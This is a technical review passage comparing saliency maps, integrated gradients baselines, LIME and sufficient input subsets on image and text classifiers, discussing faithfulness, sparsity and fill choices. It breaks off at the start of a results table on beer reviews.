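# Comparing saliency maps and input masks on image and text classifiers: faithfulness, sparsity and the choice of baseline

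## Scores, masks and the missing answer key

Saliency methods explain a single decision of a machine-learning classifier by marking the parts of the input that mattered to that decision. The result is usually a heatmap over the pixels for a photograph and a set of highlighted words for a text. People use these explanations when they need to know the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, a developer tracing an error, and a US lender legally required to state the principal reasons for refusing credit.

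The methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that they ranked the features in the same order. Choosing between methods therefore requires a way to judge explanations.

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one class from a fixed list, such as "wolf" and "husky". Its output score for a class is a number, often a probability, that is higher the more strongly the classifier favors that class. The gradient of the score gives the rate at which the score changes when each number in the input is changed slightly on its own. A feature is a unit of input that can receive credit for the score: a pixel, a block of pixels, a word, or a token (the word or word fragment that a language model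 reads as one unit).

### Attributions and masks

An attribution, or saliency map, gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output of the model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it relative to a second input, the baseline, which represents the absence of information. Given a network F, an input x = (x1, …, xn) and a baseline x′, the attribution is a list (a1, …, an) in which ai is the contribution of xi to F(x). A mask is coarser because it records only whether to keep or remove each feature. Its size is the share of features it keeps.

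Researchers routinely convert attributions into masks and masks into attributions. To get a mask from an attribution, they keep every feature above some threshold or, most commonly according to Shanklin and colleagues, the k features with the highest scores, for a k they choose. To get an attribution from a mask, they give each pixel inside the mask a number, in the simplest version 1, and every other pixel zero. Combining many masks gives a finer attribution. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, records the classifier's score for each altered picture, and fits a weighted sum of the patches to those scores, using the weights as the attribution.

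The k features with the highest individual scores are not always the best set of k, because two of them may carry the same evidence while a lower-ranked feature would have added something new.

A mask also doesn't show whether the features it keeps are sufficient or necessary for the classifier's decision. They are sufficient if the decision stays the same when all other features are removed, and necessary if it changes when only they are removed. A set can have either property without the other. For monotonic classifiers, roughly those in which restoring more of an image never reverses the decision, *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that every sufficient set overlaps every necessary one. Otherwise, removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient set intact and the decision unchanged.

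### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities of an explanation that many earlier papers had conflated: faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

The best-known illustration comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "Wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "Husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. If this classifier misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf, a faithful map would highlight the snow rather than the animal. Anyone who expected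 to see ears and a muzzle would think that map looked wrong and an unfaithful map centred on the muzzle looked right.

The experiment also tested how such maps affect people's judgment. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, first without explanations and then with them. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is good evidence that a map can expose a fault, but weaker evidence that LIME's maps are accurate in general, because the fault was severe and the researchers had planted it.

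How well an explanation helps users is a poor measure of its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier worked. Mistaking a helpful explanation for a faithful one matters most when someone acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads an explanation of a predicted risk of reoffending and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

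Both kinds of mismatch occur in medical imaging. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, point out that a heatmap may highlight a lesion even though altering that region hardly changes the prediction. A faithful map may still be clinically useless if the model relies on a confounder, a feature that merely accompanies the disease in the data.

### Why there is no answer key

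Explanations can be scored against human annotations, such as the boxes or outlines around objects in large image collections and the highlighted passages in some text collections. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) points out that these annotations record where a target is, which may not be where the model finds its evidence. If a classifier recognises a husky by the surrounding snow, a faithful map of the snow would fail against an annotator's outline of the dog, while an unfaithful map of the muzzle would pass.

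The same thing happens with classifiers that nobody has sabotaged. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which their method, integrated gradients, credited pixels on the leaf as well as the insect. The leaf may well have helped the network, but a score that counts only the credit inside the box would treat the leaf's credit as an error.

People do not always agree on the annotations either. For *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), four annotators marked the passages they thought relevant in samples from several text datasets. Agreement was high on one dataset, moderate on two and generally low on the others, though the annotators had only three samples per dataset in common.

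Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write out the correct explanations in advance, so better annotators would not solve the problem. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the fact that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and must rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, which can lead to different conclusions.

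"Not observable" here means that there is no agreed way to reduce the network's millions of operations to a short list of important pixels. Anyone who has the network can still read every weight and repeat every multiplication. In *Beyond Faithfulness*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) conclude that a saliency map is an abstraction that has to discard information to be readable, and that complete accuracy is the wrong goal for it. Jacovi and Goldberg keep the goal but treat it as a matter of degree, so that an explanation can be faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. Researchers also disagree about what exactly to measure, since several formal criteria fit the general notion of faithfulness.

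Without an answer key, researchers usually test an explanation on the model by removing the features the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues explain that the result is hard to interpret because the altered picture may be an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may lower the score. They found no empirical test that could distinguish between a bad attribution method, a misbehaving model and an artefact of the alteration, so they turned to axioms, general requirements that any attribution should meet.

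The husky classifier is a partial exception, because its makers arranged what it would learn. But they observed that it answered "Wolf" when there was snow "or light background at the bottom", and photographs that contain both can't be used to tell which one it learned.

### Where the baseline or fill enters

Removing a feature is easier for text than for images. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, note that many text classifiers accept input of any length, so a word can be deleted, although the remaining sentence may be unlike anything in the training data. An image classifier expects a value at every pixel, so a removed pixel needs a replacement value that represents "no information". This choice comes up at three points.

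The choice of baseline first matters in the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by comparison with how people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For object recognition they propose a black image. Boggust and colleagues point out that this could do harm with X-rays, where a fracture often appears as a black line in the bone. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's credit by its difference from the baseline, so the black pixels of the fracture get none. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against, and in some cases to compute scores against several baselines. The advice is sound, but it makes the scores depend on the user's choice as well as on the model.

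Masks need a fill, the value that replaces each removed feature. Sokol and Flach show how much the choice of fill can change a classifier's output. Inception v3, a standard image network, labelled their picture of a husky in snow "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. They divided the picture into 11 segments and removed all but the one that LIME ranked highest. When they filled each removed segment with its own average colour, the probability of "Eskimo dog" was still 77%. With black, it was 9%, and "Siberian husky" led with 59%. Whether that one segment is sufficient for "Eskimo dog" therefore depends on the fill. Average colours leave many outlines in place, and the average colour of the snow is an off-white that still resembles snow.

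Sokol and Flach take this as a reason to doubt that snow mattered as much as the original husky study suggested. But they used an ordinary network, not that study's deliberately bad classifier, which responded to snow on 60 unaltered photographs with no fill involved. The finding therefore concerns LIME's maps, not that classifier's behaviour. It also applies to any mask that is guaranteed to be sufficient. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) states that its pixel sets are guaranteed to reproduce the classification against the baseline value supplied, and that they sometimes do so with very low confidence.

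Deletion tests, which score an explanation by replacing parts of the input, also require a choice of fill. Poolpol and colleagues ran one on a classifier of breast MRI scans, replacing image patches from the most to the least salient and recording the model's confidence. The score is the area under the confidence curve, and lower is better. With a black fill, six maps scored between 0.346 and 0.358 and a random ordering of the patches scored 0.355, so the test barely separated the maps from chance. When the researchers instead removed the patches from the network's computation entirely, the same maps scored between 0.336 and 0.417 and the random ordering scored 0.512. Gradient Attention Rollout ranked first with a black fill, while Grad-CAM ranked first with a white fill and with a fill of each image's lowest intensity, though the margins were smaller than the uncertainty. The study covers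 one task and a model with an accuracy of 0.57, which limits what it implies about the methods, but it shows that a ranking is hard to interpret without knowing the fill that produced it.

### A model with two sufficient features

Opacity is only part of the trouble, as a model small enough to write on one line makes clear. Shrikumar and colleagues use it to illustrate saturation, the condition in which an output has reached its ceiling and further evidence cannot raise it:

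f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2), at the input (1, 1).

Each of the two features is coded 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the output is 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. Either feature is therefore sufficient for an output of 1, but neither is necessary. When both are present, the output changes only if both are removed. A sentiment classifier might respond in much this way to a review that calls a film both "superb" and "magnificent".

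Even though we know exactly how this model works, how much credit each feature deserves depends on what "credit" means. If it means a fair share of the output, each feature gets half, since the two play identical roles. If it means the effect of removing a single feature, neither gets any, since removing one changes nothing, and the gradient at (1, 1) is also zero. If it means membership in a smallest sufficient set, one feature, chosen arbitrarily, gets all the credit, since either is enough on its own.

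Shanklin and colleagues consider a similar practical case, in which a credit model applies a penalty if either of two factors is adverse. If both are adverse, correcting one leaves the penalty in place. A method that changes one factor at a time therefore assigns no importance to either, and a refusal letter based on it would leave out the cause of the penalty.

### What sparse explanations leave out

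People want sparse explanations, which credit only a few features. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight. Plain gradients can have this problem because, as Boggust and colleagues note, they sometimes give almost every pixel in an image a nonzero value.

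In the two-feature model, the smallest sufficient mask keeps either x1 alone or x2 alone. Each mask correctly identifies a sufficient feature, but a reader who sees only the x1 mask will probably conclude that x2 did not matter.

Real classifiers have this kind of redundancy. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and looks for minimal sets of patches that preserve at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence when the other patches are set to zero or heavily blurred. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports this kind of search on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. About 30% of them had more than one such set, even when the sets could share at most one of the 49 patches. For these images, a method that returns a single set shows only one of the nearly separate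 grounds for the classifier's decision.

The number of alternatives can be very large. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) considers an all-green image and a classifier that checks only whether at least half the pixels, rounded down, are green. Any selection of exactly that many pixels is a minimal sufficient set, so a 49-pixel image has about 63 trillion of them.

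No reader could use such a list, and a longer list is not always more informative. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (2019) argues against listing every explanation for this second reason. It also cites a finding that people prefer explanations with some redundancy, which is a reason not to make a mask as small as possible. One compromise is to return a few sufficient sets that do not overlap, as the greedy method called sufficient input subsets does.

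## Integrated gradients from black, white and blurred baselines

Integrated gradients (IG) assigns credit by tracking how the classifier's score changes from a baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues designed it to handle saturation. For example, in the two-feature model f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2), both gradients are zero at the input (1, 1) because the output has already reached its maximum.

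Trained networks reach such ceilings too. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) gradually changed a baseline image into a photograph and recorded the score that the image classifier Inception V4 gave the correct class. The score rose early and then flattened, so a gradient taken at the finished photograph misses the changes that produced the score.

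### From a gradient to an integral

Write x′ for the baseline and x for the input. At a fraction α of the way from one to the other, the blended input is x′ + α(x − x′). With a black baseline, α = 0.3 gives the photograph at 30% of its brightness. IG takes the gradient for feature i at every such point, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature travelled:

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xi] dα

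The credits of all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′), the score on the input minus the score on the baseline. This property, the completeness axiom, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the path, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum of each feature's gradient times the difference between its input and baseline values. Integrating this rate over the path gives the total change in score.

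In the two-feature model, both gradients are 1 when x1 + x2 is below 1 and 0 when it is above 1. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sum reaches 1 halfway, so each average gradient is 1/2. From (1/2, 0), the sum reaches 1 after a third of the path, and from (1, 0) it is already 1 at the start.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Average gradient | Credit of x1 | Credit of x2 | Sum of credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
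| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 | 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 | 1 |
| (1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

For every baseline, the credits add up to 1 minus the output at the baseline, as completeness requires. Changing only the baseline makes the two features appear equally important, unequally important or irrelevant. With the baseline (1, 0), x2 changes over its full range but gets no credit, because x1 alone already keeps the output at 1.

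Since completeness holds for any baseline, it can't show which baseline is right. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing one whose score is near zero, so that the credits divide up the output itself. That advice favours (0, 0) here, but they warn that a low score is not enough. Someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope to make the network score it zero for "elephant", and credits measured from that picture could reflect the tampering. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal. Deciding whether it does takes a judgement about the data, which can't be calculated from the network.

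A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points. With the baseline (0, 0) and m = 5, the gradient is 1 at two of the five points, so each feature gets 0.4 and the sum is 0.8 instead of 1. With m = 25, each gets 0.48 and the sum is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps to come within 5% of the correct total, and between 100 and 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking the sum and raising m if it is off. This check catches approximation errors but not credit given to the wrong feature. The same calculation works for neurons inside a network, and one of the mask methods built on a logical solver applies it to the first layer.

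The path from baseline to input also matters. If x1 goes from 0 to 1 before x2 moves, x1 gets all the credit; in the reverse order, x2 does. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path, among those fixed in advance, that always gives equal credit to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. Methods based on the Shapley value from game theory, which average over all the orders in which features could move, also treat such features equally, but their results can differ from those of IG. For min(x1, x2) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), IG gives all the credit to x1 because x1 is always the smaller value along the straight line. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

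### Pixels in the baseline colour

The factor (xi − x′i) is zero for any feature with the same value in the input and the baseline. The black line of a fracture therefore gets zero attribution under a black baseline, however much the network relies on it.

In a second small model, the baseline determines which pixel gets the credit. The model detects dark objects on bright backgrounds from two pixels, a background pixel b and an object pixel d, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its score is b × (1 − d). For a black object on a white background, b = 1, d = 0 and the score is 1. Changing either pixel to the opposite extreme would reduce the score to 0. A black baseline differs from this image only in b, so the background pixel gets a credit of 1 and the object pixel gets 0. A white baseline differs only in d, so the credits are reversed, and completeness holds in both cases.

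Real networks produce the same pattern. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) applied IG with a black baseline to a photograph of a black beetle. IG credited bright background pixels and left out the centre of the insect. With black and white baselines together, it credited both dark and bright pixels. In the maps by Sturmfels and colleagues, the black parts of a killer whale got no credit, while the green background behind a goldfinch did.

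Sturmfels and colleagues point out that a feature at its baseline value gets zero credit by design, since a missing feature should not count as important. This is a problem when the value chosen to represent "missing" also carries information. They give the example of a medical model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's recorded level is 0, which would be fatal, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros assigns blood sugar no importance in the prediction of high risk.

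### Five ways to represent missing pixels

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines on four ImageNet photographs that Inception V4 classified correctly, using 500 steps for the integral. A constant-colour baseline, whether black or any other colour, uses that colour to represent missing information, so pixels of that colour get zero attribution even when they are part of the main object.

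The maximum-distance baseline avoids this by replacing every colour value with the value farthest from it in the valid range. This makes dark values fully bright and bright values fully dark, so every value differs from the baseline by at least half the range. But the result resembles a high-contrast negative of the photograph, and Sturmfels and colleagues object that it contains a lot of information about the original. The credits therefore no longer measure a change from having no information.

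A blurred copy of the photograph, used as the baseline, lacks fine detail but keeps broad areas of colour. Integrated gradients therefore tends to give more credit to pixels that differ from their neighbours, such as those on edges and in textures. Blurring hardly changes pixels in smooth areas, so they get little credit, and the middle of an evenly coloured object can drop out of the map whatever its colour.

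Noise baselines do not favour any one colour. The uniform baseline gives every pixel a random value from the valid range. This assumes that all values are equally likely and that neighbouring pixels are unrelated. Some of the random values will be close to the photograph's by chance, and those pixels receive less attribution, which leaves random gaps in the map. The Gaussian baseline adds noise to the photograph, which assumes that the missing value is near the actual one. Much of the photograph remains in the baseline when the noise is weak, and the baseline approaches uniform noise as the noise gets stronger.

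Averaging over many baselines fills the random gaps left by a single one. Expected gradients repeatedly draws a baseline from a chosen distribution and a random point on the line from that baseline to the input. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between input and baseline, then averages the results. The credits add up to the score on the input minus the average score on the baselines. With training images as baselines, values from the same position in other pictures stand in for a missing pixel, so a black pixel can receive credit when the other picture is brighter there. The average needs more samples than ordinary IG to converge, and the user has to choose a distribution instead of a single image.

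To compare the baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images, removed the pixels with the most credit and measured the fall in the network's output. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline can score better when it resembles whatever replaces the removed pixels. In another test, they removed a box around the centre of each map's credit. All the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than a map of random noise, possibly because the main object is usually near the middle of the picture. They reached no conclusion about which baseline is best.

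They also warn against choosing by eye. They used a network that classified handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, on images where the brightness of the top left corner encoded the correct digit. Removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients with training images as baselines highlighted the corner, whereas a simple edge detector traced the digit and looked more sensible. The corner's brightness runs from 0 (black) for the digit 0 to 255 for the digit 9, so IG with a black baseline would give the corner no credit on any image of a 0.

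### Changing the path, the unit of credit or the question

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues attribute much of the speckle in IG maps to irrelevant pixels that happen to have large gradients along the straight line from baseline to image. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, they keep the baseline but change the path. At each step, their method computes the gradients, selects the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest ones, and moves only those toward their values in the photograph. Pixels with large gradients move later, when their gradients may have shrunk. The method still satisfies completeness, but it also still gives no credit to pixels whose baseline and final values are the same. With a black baseline on ImageNet photographs, agreement with human annotations, a measure of plausibility, rose from 0.655 to 0.712 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On retina scans it fell from 0.833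 to 0.619, and recovered to 0.863 only when the researchers forced the path to return to the straight line at 20 points. On a test that restores the credited regions to an image and measures the network's score, the method without these forced returns gained less, from 0.499 to 0.516 on the same ImageNet network.

XRAI assigns credit to regions instead of single pixels. Its designers constructed two-pixel functions with a sharp peak, where a small change to either pixel reverses the decision. They found that IG could still give one of the pixels no credit because of how the function behaved far from the peak, but that the sum over both pixels was reliable. XRAI therefore divides the image into overlapping segments at six levels of coarseness and computes IG from a black and a white baseline. Starting with an empty mask, it repeatedly adds the segment with the highest average credit per pixel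 until the mask covers the image. The order in which segments are added ranks the regions. In a test on the Inception network that gradually sharpens a blurred image, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues report a score of 0.530 for IG with a black baseline, 0.601 with black and white, and 0.720 for XRAI. Adding the white baseline accounts for a little over a third of the improvement. Every pixel's distances from black and white add up to the full range, but the gradients along the two paths can still differ, so using both baselines doesn't ensure equal credit.

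*GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) uses the baseline to explain why the classifier chose one class instead of another named class. The baseline is the nearest realistic image of the other class, made by a generative network trained with the classifier in the loop. When a handwritten 0 is compared with a 6, the generator keeps the C-shaped stroke, erases the top right and closes the lower loop, so the credit falls on the strokes that differ. When "apple" is compared with "orange", the fruit's colour changes and the map covers the whole fruit, whereas other baselines often picked out edges or background. IG gives zero credit to everything the two images share, so the map shows only what differs between them. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves that if the baseline differs from the input only in the features that cause the difference in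 prediction, those features get all the credit. But if the generator fails to change a feature that the classifier uses, that feature disappears from the explanation. The map also leaves out features that apples and oranges share, such as their round shape, which may have led the classifier to predict "apple" in the first place.

### Baselines for words

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. IG treats these numbers as the features and adds up their credits to get one credit for the token. The baseline for a word is therefore another embedding, and there are several candidates. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) defines four for the language model RoBERTa:

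- zeros in every position
- the embedding of the padding token, which fills up short texts to a standard length
- the embedding of the mask token, which stands for a hidden word during training
- the average of all the embeddings in the model's table.

The study leaves the markers for the start and end of the text unchanged in the baseline, so that they get no credit.

Sundararajan and colleagues used zeros as the baseline for text, though they admitted that a list of zeros, unlike a black image, is not a valid input to the network. They reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents the least important word possible. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for the mask token because it is trained to stand in for any word, whereas training does not fix where the padding embedding lies, so it could be close to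 a meaningful word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) gives some support for this. The model's output was 0.07 for a text of 100 mask tokens, close to the recommended zero, but 1.12 for 100 padding tokens. For a single token, the two outputs were almost the same, at 1.36 and 1.40.

The path between input and baseline is also a problem for text. An image halfway between a photograph and black is a darker photograph, which a network can at least process as a picture. But there is usually no word halfway between the embedding of "good" and the padding embedding, because the embedding table has a finite number of entries and the model normally receives only those. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, therefore bend the path so that its points lie close to real words. They pick the next point from a word's nearest neighbours,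 then adjust it so that every number in the embedding keeps moving in one direction toward the baseline. On one set of film reviews, this cut the average distance to the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229. With a padding baseline, their method did better than IG in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

Enguehard repeated the comparison with a mask baseline, and plain IG did better. In all nine combinations, removing the words that IG ranked highest lowered the predicted probability more. The choice of baseline seems to have mattered more here than keeping the path near real words. IG also changes every word at once and can pass through sentences with a different meaning. Enguehard's own method addresses this by moving one word at a time from the mask embedding to its actual value while holding the others fixed. This gives up completeness for the sentence as a whole, and it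 can miss redundant evidence. In a review that contains both "superb" and "magnificent", for example, it could give neither word credit, because the other stays in place.

Many current language models write text one token at a time and have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that such models have never learned to treat any token as missing information, and that zeros and padding are out-of-distribution inputs for them. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that IG from a zero baseline gave far too much credit to the earliest tokens in a text and obscured the word that decided the prediction. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that read both text and pictures, still used the older defaults, replacing the user's words with padding and the picture with black.

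### Noise baselines and learned paths

Recent work on images has changed either the baseline or the path. *FRInGe* (2026) describes attempts to depend less on a single baseline by averaging over several, including one in particle physics that uses ordinary background events instead of zeros. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a growing number of alternative paths, including some that sharpen a blurred image and others that a generative model keeps close to realistic pictures.

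Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested whether generative paths are worth using. Methods that use these paths rely on a network that turns noise into images. Running the network backwards from a photograph produces a noise image, which serves as the baseline, and the intermediate images form a curved path. These methods therefore change both the baseline and the path, so earlier comparisons with black-baseline IG did not show which change had helped. Kavak and Wachinger show that changing the baseline changes the total credit shared among the features, while changing the path between the same endpoints can only move credit from some features to others. If the score is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, changing the path has no effect on the credit each feature receives.

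They then varied one thing at a time, on three image collections and two networks. When they kept each generated noise image but replaced the curved path with a straight line, the straight line was significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3 for a diffusion generator. For a second generator, PixelDiT, it was better in 10 and worse in 13. Swapping the noise images between photographs improved the scores on a deletion test in every setting, so the baseline did not need to match its photograph. A single image of plain random noise, made without a generator, scored better than the full diffusion method in 40 comparisons and worse in none. Against PixelDiT, it scored better in 23 and worse in 5.

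Averaging straight-line IG over 16 noise images worked best overall, ranking first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. On the deletion test, where lower is better, it scored 0.090, compared with 0.264 for IG from black, but it takes 16 times as many gradient calculations. A single noise image, which takes no more calculations than ordinary IG, scored 0.127, and expected gradients with training images scored 0.174. On the matching insertion test, where higher is better, expected gradients scored 0.372 and the single noise image 0.347. These results don't establish that noise is a better baseline than real pictures for the same amount of computation.

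The tests may also have favoured noise baselines, because they replaced removed pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is much closer to the mid-grey at the centre of the noise values than to black. But noise baselines also did better in a check that removes no pixels and compares a method's maps for two different classes on the same photograph. On a scale where 1 means identical maps, IG from black scored 0.61 and the average over noise images scored 0.40, so the maps from noise baselines depended more on the class.

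## Smallest sufficient word and pixel sets, against integrated gradients and LIME

An attribution divides credit among all the features. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method of sufficient input subsets (SIS), which instead looks for a few features that would have been enough for the decision on their own. SIS needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients or weights, so it works with any model.

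### How the search works

Let f(x) be the model's score for the input x, and let τ be the lowest score that the user counts as a decision for the class. SIS applies only to inputs with f(x) ≥ τ. For a set S of features, let xS be the input that keeps the features in S and replaces all the others with a fill. The set is sufficient if f(xS) ≥ τ.

The goal is a collection of subsets that share no features and meet three criteria:

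- Each subset is sufficient.
- No smaller set inside a subset is sufficient.
- The features outside the collection are not sufficient, even all together.

A text of 100 words has about 10³⁰ possible subsets, far too many to check, so the algorithm is greedy:

1. **Backward selection.** Starting from the whole input, it tries removing each remaining feature on its own, then permanently removes the one whose loss leaves the highest score. It repeats this until no features are left and records the order.
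2. **Building back up.** Starting from an input made entirely of fill, it restores features in reverse order, the last removed first, until the score reaches τ. The restored features are the first subset.
3. **Repeating.** It removes that subset from the original input. If the remaining features still reach τ, it runs the first two steps on them to find another subset. Otherwise it stops.

Every trial scores the remaining features together, so the search can keep words that matter only in combination. The sweep continues after the score first drops below τ because the score may rise above it again. For one handwritten 9, stopping at the first drop would have given a larger and less recognisable subset than the full sweep did.

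With p features, one sweep takes p + (p − 1) + … + 1 trials, or about p²/2. Finding k subsets therefore takes on the order of p² × k calls to the model. A 150-word review needs 11,325 calls per sweep, while a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels needs about 4 billion. Running the trials of each step in parallel shortens the running time but does not reduce the computation.

Carter and colleagues prove that each subset is the smallest sufficient set its own sweep passed through, and that removing any single feature from it takes the score below τ. They also prove that removing the whole collection of subsets from the input takes the score below τ, unless the collection covers the entire input.

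Neither property guarantees that a subset is the smallest possible. Suppose that τ is 0.85 and that "amazing" alone scores 0.90, while "nice" and "smell" score 0.95 together but less than 0.85 separately. If the other pairs score less than 0.95, the sweep removes "amazing" first. The first subset is then "nice" and "smell", and "amazing" alone is the second. The first property also covers only the removal of one feature at a time, so removing two together might still leave a sufficient set.

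The collection can also omit alternatives that overlap. If "nice smell" and "nice aroma" are both sufficient, SIS can return only one of them, because its subsets cannot share "nice". *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) instead collects as many minimal sets of image patches as it can find, using beam search to follow several candidate sets at once.

### The two-feature model and the average fill

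The model f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2) outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). With a fill of 0 and a threshold of 1, removing either feature leaves the output at 1, so the first choice is a tie. If the sweep removes x1 first, removing x2 next takes the output to 0. Restoring x2 brings it back to 1, so {x2} is the first sufficient subset. The remaining feature, x1, is also sufficient, so {x1} is the second.

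IG from (0, 0) gives each feature a credit of 1/2. It gives the same credits for the model x1/2 + x2/2, which reaches 1 only with both features. SIS distinguishes the two models because it returns a single subset containing both features for the second. Carter and colleagues prove a general version of this for models that combine several pattern detectors, each using separate features and passing the threshold only when its pattern is complete. SIS returns one subset per pattern if the model takes the highest detector score, and a single subset containing all the patterns if it takes the lowest.

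In practice, SIS fills each removed feature with its average value in the data. If each feature of the two-feature model is present in a fifth of the data, the average input is (0.2, 0.2), the model outputs 0.4 for it, and the two subsets stay the same. If each is present in half the data, the model already outputs 1 for the average input (0.5, 0.5), and SIS returns nothing. Carter and colleagues accept this consequence. If the average input receives the same decision, they regard that decision as a default, which is hard to attribute to any particular feature.

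For text, the average is taken over the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. Carter and colleagues tested it by replacing 10,000 randomly chosen words in beer reviews and recording the change in the predicted aroma rating, which runs from 0 to 1. With the average embedding, the mean change was close to zero and the standard deviation was 0.013, compared with 0.018 for random words from the reviews. Zeros, the padding token and deletion all changed predictions more, which Carter and colleagues took as a sign that these replacements carry more information. The results support using the average for a single missing word. But a typical SIS subset keeps about 4% of a review, and the test does not show how the network responds when average embeddings replace the other 96%.

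### Beer reviews: the contest with IG and LIME

The main comparison used a recurrent network, which reads text word by word, trained to predict reviewers' ratings of a beer's aroma, appearance and palate. A predicted rating of at least 0.85 counted as a positive decision and one of 0.45 or less as negative. Most reviews had one or two sufficient subsets for aroma. Typical positive ones were "smell amazing wonderful" and "creme brulee brulee", and typical negative ones were "awful" and "skunky skunky".

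SIS was compared with three other methods. The simplest removed each word on its own and ranked the words by how much the prediction changed. The second was IG, with the average embedding as its baseline. The third was LIME, which for text deletes random selections of words and fits a weighted sum with one weight per word. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that this random sampling makes the weights uncertain.

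A weighted sum also cannot represent a ceiling on the model's output. If LIME weights all four combinations of present and absent features equally in the two-feature model, the best fit is 1/4 + x1/2 + x2/2. This fit gives each feature the same credit as IG does, but it predicts 1.25 at (1, 1), where the true output is 1.

Carter and colleagues first cut each rival method's selection to the length of the SIS subsets, and many of these selections fell well short of the threshold. They then added words in each rival method's order of importance until the selection reached the threshold. The table gives the median share of the review that each method kept, with the longest selection in brackets.

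| Rating | SIS | One word at a time | LIME | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
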